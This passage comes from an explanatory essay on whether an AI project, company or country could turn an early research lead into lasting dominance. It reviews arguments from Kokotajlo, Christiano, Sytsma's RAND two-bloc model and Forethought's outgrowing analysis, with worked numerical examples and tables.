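3. Leads of that length are fairly common, and an AI project could keep one for a few years. Leaks and spying would not speed up as much as research, and investors would support a project that had nothing to sell.

The project could dominate while making only a small part of the world's discoveries. It could use everything that others published as well as its own secret discoveries, so it could know more than any single rival. Kokotajlo put the chance that some project would be able to dominate at 30% or more.

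He later withdrew the argument in a review of his own essay, because he had confused a lead counted in secret ideas with a lead measured in time. When everyone's progress speeds up, a follower needs less time to match a given number of secret ideas. He compared the projects to two cars with a strong wind behind them. If the wind provides most of the acceleration, the front car's lead grows slightly in distance but shrinks in seconds.

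An invented example shows how much depends on the leader's share of all discoveries. Suppose the world makes 100 discoveries a year and the leader has 300 secret discoveries, equal to three years of the world's output. The pace then rises to 1,000 a year, and the leader keeps all its new discoveries secret while everyone else publishes theirs.

| Leader's share of discoveries | Lag just after the speed-up | Lag three years later | Time until the leader has 30 years' worth of secrets at the old pace |
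|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 months | 8 months | 27 years |
| 30% | 5 months | 21 months | 9 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 43 months | 5.4 years |

A leader with a tenth of the discoveries would take decades to build the kind of lead Kokotajlo meant. He still thought a company doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff could probably dominate. In the example, where progress becomes ten times faster, such a company would need nine years to build that lead. If progress became 100 times faster, it would need less than one.

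It is also unclear whether a lead in time or in ideas matters more for dominance. In the first row, the speed-up cuts the lag from over three years to eight months but doubles the number of secret discoveries. Kokotajlo was unsure which measure to use.

Christiano had argued against the original essay, much as he had against Bostrom, that selling technology pays better than hoarding it. A project that sold nothing would have less money to buy chips and other companies' technology, so it would fall behind rivals that traded. Kokotajlo replied that investors could pay for such a project for several years, or that a government could tax the whole economy to fund it. Christiano agreed that a major world power might pull ahead this way, but not a company.

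### Building the next model with the leader's AI

Automated research might also give followers a new way to catch up. The economist Parker Whitfill imagines OpenAI using GPT-6 to build GPT-7, and GPT-7 to build GPT-8. A follower with access to GPT-8 could use it to build GPT-9 without having paid to develop the earlier models, and could then overtake OpenAI after spending far less on research.

But OpenAI could keep GPT-8 to itself, sell a weaker model or one that is good only at particular tasks, or limit how much each customer can use the model. If a leader sold only models that were three months old while progress ran at ten times the old pace, its rivals would be doing research with AI that was behind by 30 months of progress at the old pace. Whitfill's argument is strongest if several leading companies compete for customers, since any of them could sell the follower a recent model. The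 argument also holds if the follower steals the model and has enough compute to run it.

Keeping everything in-house has disadvantages for the leader too. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) considers the ratio of how much an improvement in AI speeds up further research to how quickly further progress gets harder. If the ratio is above 1, each improvement leads to later improvements that together exceed it. If it is below 1, the effects die away.

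Each unit of improvement can lead to more than 1 further unit across several companies, even if it leads to less than 1 within any single company. Suppose an improvement worth 10 units at either of two companies leads to 7 more units there and 4 at the other. The total new improvement then grows each round, from 10 units to 11 to 12.1. If one company stops sharing, its own improvements shrink from 10 to 7 to 4.9, because the other company can no longer build on them and share the results. The other company's improvements eventually die away too, even if the secretive company keeps reading its work.

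This supports Hanson's view that isolated groups lose out, but only if each company's own ratio is below 1. A leader with a ratio above 1 could keep accelerating alone. The ratio for any real company is unknown. Existing tests measure how well AI does research tasks, but Burtsev notes that they do not measure how much an improvement in AI speeds up the development of its successors.

### Sytsma's model of two competing blocs

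*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, models when an early lead in AI would turn into lasting economic dominance. The model has two blocs, each a country or group of countries, and AI that can replace human workers completely. Sytsma tracks the gaps between the blocs in technology (*x*), in how widely they use AI (*z*) and in hardware (*h*). Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the blocs, so 0 means they are level, 1 means the leader has 2.7 times as much, and 4.6 means it has 100 times as much.

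After the leader's initial advantages have faded, the gaps change each year as follows (with letters simplified from Sytsma's):

change in *x* = *λx* + *βz*

change in *z* = *dz* + *ρx* − a penalty if hardware is short

change in *h* = *kh* + *μy*

Here *y* is the gap in income. The term *λ* describes how a technology gap affects itself. If *λ* is negative, the follower learns from the leader and the gap tends to close. If it is positive, better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster, so the gap tends to grow. The terms *d* and *k* describe how the gaps in AI use and hardware affect themselves, and are always negative. The remaining terms link the gaps to one another. Wider use of AI produces data that improves the technology (*β*), better technology encourages wider use (*ρ*), and a richer bloc buys more hardware (*μ*).

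When hardware is plentiful, the blocs converge only if

*λ* + *d* < 0 and *λd* > *βρ*

If *λ* and *d* are both −0.2, then *λd* is 0.04. The gaps close if *β* and *ρ* are both 0.1, because *βρ* is then 0.01, which is less than *λd*. They widen if *β* and *ρ* are both 0.9, because *βρ* is then 0.81. A leader can pull away even while its technology leaks, as long as using AI and improving it reinforce each other strongly enough. If *λ* is positive, convergence is impossible, because *λd* is then negative and *βρ* is not. The conditions for convergence differ when hardware is scarce, but a positive *λ* still rules it out.

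Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with random values for most of the parameters. The leader's initial advantage lasted between 3 and 24 months, and investment responded either quickly or slowly to differences in productivity. Each range in the table covers both fast and slow responses.

| Initial advantage | Runs that converge | Runs with a hundredfold income gap within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20–24% | 39–46% |
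| 6 months | 20–22% | 45–53% |
| 12 months | 20–21% | 46–57% |
| 24 months | 20–22% | 58–62% |

Whether the blocs converge depends only on the feedback terms, not on the length of the head start. If they diverge, a longer head start makes the gap large sooner.

A hundredfold gap appeared in 2,024 runs, 96% of which had a positive *λ*. In nearly all the others, the leader got ahead by spending its extra income on hardware. The median time was about ten years for runs with a positive *λ* and 14.5 years for the rest, according to Sytsma's shorter summary of the report, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*. Sytsma also tested whether the follower could still respond once the leader was five times as rich. The strongest response, which held back the leader's research and access to hardware, prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of runs with a negative *λ* but only about 12% of runs with a positive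 one.

### Where the percentages come from

The results depend heavily on the range of values Sytsma allowed for *λ*. For each run, Sytsma drew *λ* at random between −0.30 and 0.50, with every value equally likely, so it was positive in about 62.5% of runs. At least that share of runs had to diverge, whatever the values of the other terms.

About 78% of the runs with a positive *λ* reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the others. Assuming only a one-in-five chance of a positive *λ* would therefore lower the overall share from 51% to about 20%. Sytsma presents the simulations as an exploration of what could happen, not as a forecast, and the percentages are not probabilities.

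The lower limit of −0.30 comes from research on how quickly technical knowledge loses its value, usually put at about 15% a year. There is no historical precedent for the upper limit, so Sytsma calculated it with the formula

*λ* = *θ* × *s* × (*m* − 1) × 1.4

The 1.4 is the recent yearly growth rate of AI software progress, equivalent to doubling every six months. Automation multiplies that progress by *m*, and *s* is the share of it that matters for the bloc's technology as a whole. The last term, *θ*, is the part of the speed-up that does not spill over to the follower. With *θ* at 0.25, *s* at 0.5 and *m* at 4, the formula gives

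0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4 = 0.525

which Sytsma rounds down to 0.5. The values of *m* and *s* have some support from earlier studies, but *θ* is simply an assumption, and it's the term that matters most for whether a lead lasts. If only a twentieth of the speed-up stayed with the leader, the result would be about 0.1. The formula also can't give a negative number as long as automation speeds research up. Even if everything leaked, it would give zero, whereas the blocs can converge only if *λ* is negative.

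A more basic problem is that the formula calculates a different quantity from *λ*. It gives the growth rate of the leader's technology minus that of the follower's, whereas *λ* in Sytsma's equations multiplies the existing gap. The two are equal only when the gap is exactly 1. Sytsma's full equation for technology has a separate term, *φ*, for a yearly addition to the gap, and the formula's result belongs there.

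Suppose the leader's technology starts out 65% better, a gap of 0.5 in natural logs. If the log gap grows by 0.525 a year, the leader's technology is about 23 times as good after five years and about 310 times as good after ten. If the log gap instead grows in proportion to its size, at a continuous rate of 0.525 a year, the ratio is about 1,000 after five years and a number with more than 40 digits after ten.

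Even if the result is a yearly addition, the gap could still stop growing. If the follower closes 15% of the gap each year, the gap levels off once this catch-up offsets the leader's faster growth. The table excludes the effects of wider AI use.

| Part of the speed-up the leader keeps (*θ*) | Result of the formula | As a multiplier: time for the gap to double | As a yearly addition: where the leader's advantage settles |
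|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.525 | 1.3 years | 33 times |
| 0.10 | 0.21 | 3.3 years | 4 times |
| 0.05 | 0.105 | 6.6 years | 2 times |
| 0.01 | 0.021 | 33 years | 1.15 times |

The last column still assumes that only the leader ever automates its research. If the follower automated its own four months later, the leader would have gained about 0.175, or 19%, in the meantime. A yearly addition that lasts only a few months cannot produce a hundredfold gap by itself.

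None of this rules out a positive *λ*. A leader with better AI might well improve it faster, and its advantage might grow with the gap. But the formula doesn't show whether this would happen or how strong the effect would be.

Followers in Sytsma's model also learn more slowly than those in Gan's. Even at −0.30, half of a technology gap takes more than two years to close, whereas learning from the leader alone would halve Gan's gap in about six and a half months. This is partly because Sytsma's gap covers the whole economy, which changes more slowly than AI models do. Sytsma also notes that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, a gap that grows without limit in the model would instead stop growing at some very large size.

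### Could one country outgrow everyone else?

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) reaches a similar possibility by a simpler route. If AI and robots can do all work, a country can turn its output into more workers, which produce more output. Growth might then get faster as the economy gets larger. Forethought uses the equation

output after *t* years = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

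where *Y*₀ is the starting output and *k* is the same for everyone. The table applies this to a leader with 60% of world output, growing at first by 10% a year, and a rest of the world with the other 40%.

| Year | Leader's output | Rest of the world's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 5 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 9 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 9.9 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The rest of the world stays five years behind the leader. It reaches an output of 60 in year 5 and would reach 120 in year 10. As in the four-month example, the leader comes to dominate even though its lead in years never grows. The equation gives the leader infinite output in year 10, so the equation must stop holding before then, and the size of the leader's share depends on when that happens.

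Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade freely grow like one larger economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or group of countries would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Forethought thinks the country that leads in AI might reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a comparable rise would give the United States about 70%.

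No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade would be expensive. For example, the United States would have to rediscover what ASML knows before it could make more advanced chips. Forethought argues that a country might accept this cost if its economy would soon be doubling every year or faster.

Forethought finds the spread of technology a much more serious objection. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by selling their services to foreign manufacturers. Workers in a German factory might use an American AI to learn how to build better robots, and the robots would then be in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to stop its own companies from making very profitable sales. Forethought concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large and well-coordinated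 effort to block the spread of technology. It thinks the most likely version of that effort is a group of allies extending today's restrictions on AI chips, and such a group would not be a single actor.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expects technology to spread much less once AI does all the research, because there would be no employees to bribe. Bostrom made the same argument. The commenter thinks even a small country could outgrow the rest of the world if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. The bribery argument seems plausible for research methods, but it doesn't apply to robots and machines, which foreigners could buy and take apart.

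Forethought also considers whether a single company could do it. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and would then have to build more factories, machines and other physical capital than the rest of the world has, before rivals caught up. If it began with $1 trillion of capital and had nine months, its capital would have to double every month to pass the $400 trillion that everyone else owns:

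$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion

The author, Tom Davidson, estimated that capital would at first double about once a year. At that rate, the company would need more than eight years, even if nobody else's capital grew. He later decided that capital might double faster if the company's software had already improved enormously. He considers the scenario unlikely but surprisingly plausible, partly because a company could control what it sells more easily than a country could.

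### Compute, experiments and the wider economy

The scenarios in which one company gets far ahead rely mostly on an intelligence explosion, which is rapid AI progress driven by AI systems improving their successors. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) review the evidence that better software alone could cause one. They estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, a leading company's compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ now.

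Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on the returns to research effort, *r*. This is roughly the number of times that software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. If AI does all the research and nothing else holds it back, each doubling of total research takes

2^(1 − *r*)

times as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, so each doubling would take between 87% and 54% as long as the last. At those values, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half. Below 1, each doubling would take longer and progress would fade.

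These estimates describe whole areas of research, in which people could read each other's work. A secretive company that relied mainly on its own discoveries might have lower returns. The estimates are also uncertain, and Chan and colleagues describe several other things that could slow progress:

- Researchers need compute to test their ideas. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models, the limited data suggest that software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion. Nobody yet knows whether they do.
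- Training data could run short in fields such as biology, where computers can't quickly check a model's own attempts as they can in mathematics.
- Some research tasks may be hard to automate.
- Training a leading model can take three months or more, though companies can also keep improving a model they have already trained.

A bottleneck slows all research, but it also narrows the gap between leaders and followers. Suppose automation can speed up 90% of the work in AI research but not the other 10%. If the leader's AI does its part 100 times faster than people did, the whole job takes 0.1 + 0.9/100, or about 11%, of the old time, so research becomes 9.2 times faster. If the follower's AI is only 20 times faster than people, its research still becomes 6.9 times faster. The leader therefore progresses only about a third faster than the follower, even though its AI works five times as fast.

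Long training runs have a similar effect. In Burtsev's model, an improvement speeds up later research only after a company has built it into a new system. In each development cycle, the effect of an improvement can grow by at most the ratio described earlier, however much compute the company has. With a ratio of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, the effect would take at least ten months to double.

If compute for experiments is the main limit on research progress, owning more of it gives a lead that is hard to copy. But even Google, with about a quarter of the world's AI compute, would also need much better methods to outpace everyone else combined, and would have to stop those methods from leaking.

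Better data could settle some of this. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) want companies to report how much of their research spending goes on staff, on experiments and on running AI researchers. They add that AI that does well on tests may not make a company much more productive, because the company also has to fit it into its existing work.

The outcome also depends on how much of the economy takes part. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill argue that if better software is enough to drive an intelligence explosion, power would by default concentrate in one country or company, which could run the whole process on computers it already has. If progress also needs better chips and more factories, many countries and industries would take part, and chipmakers could sell to the leader's rivals too.
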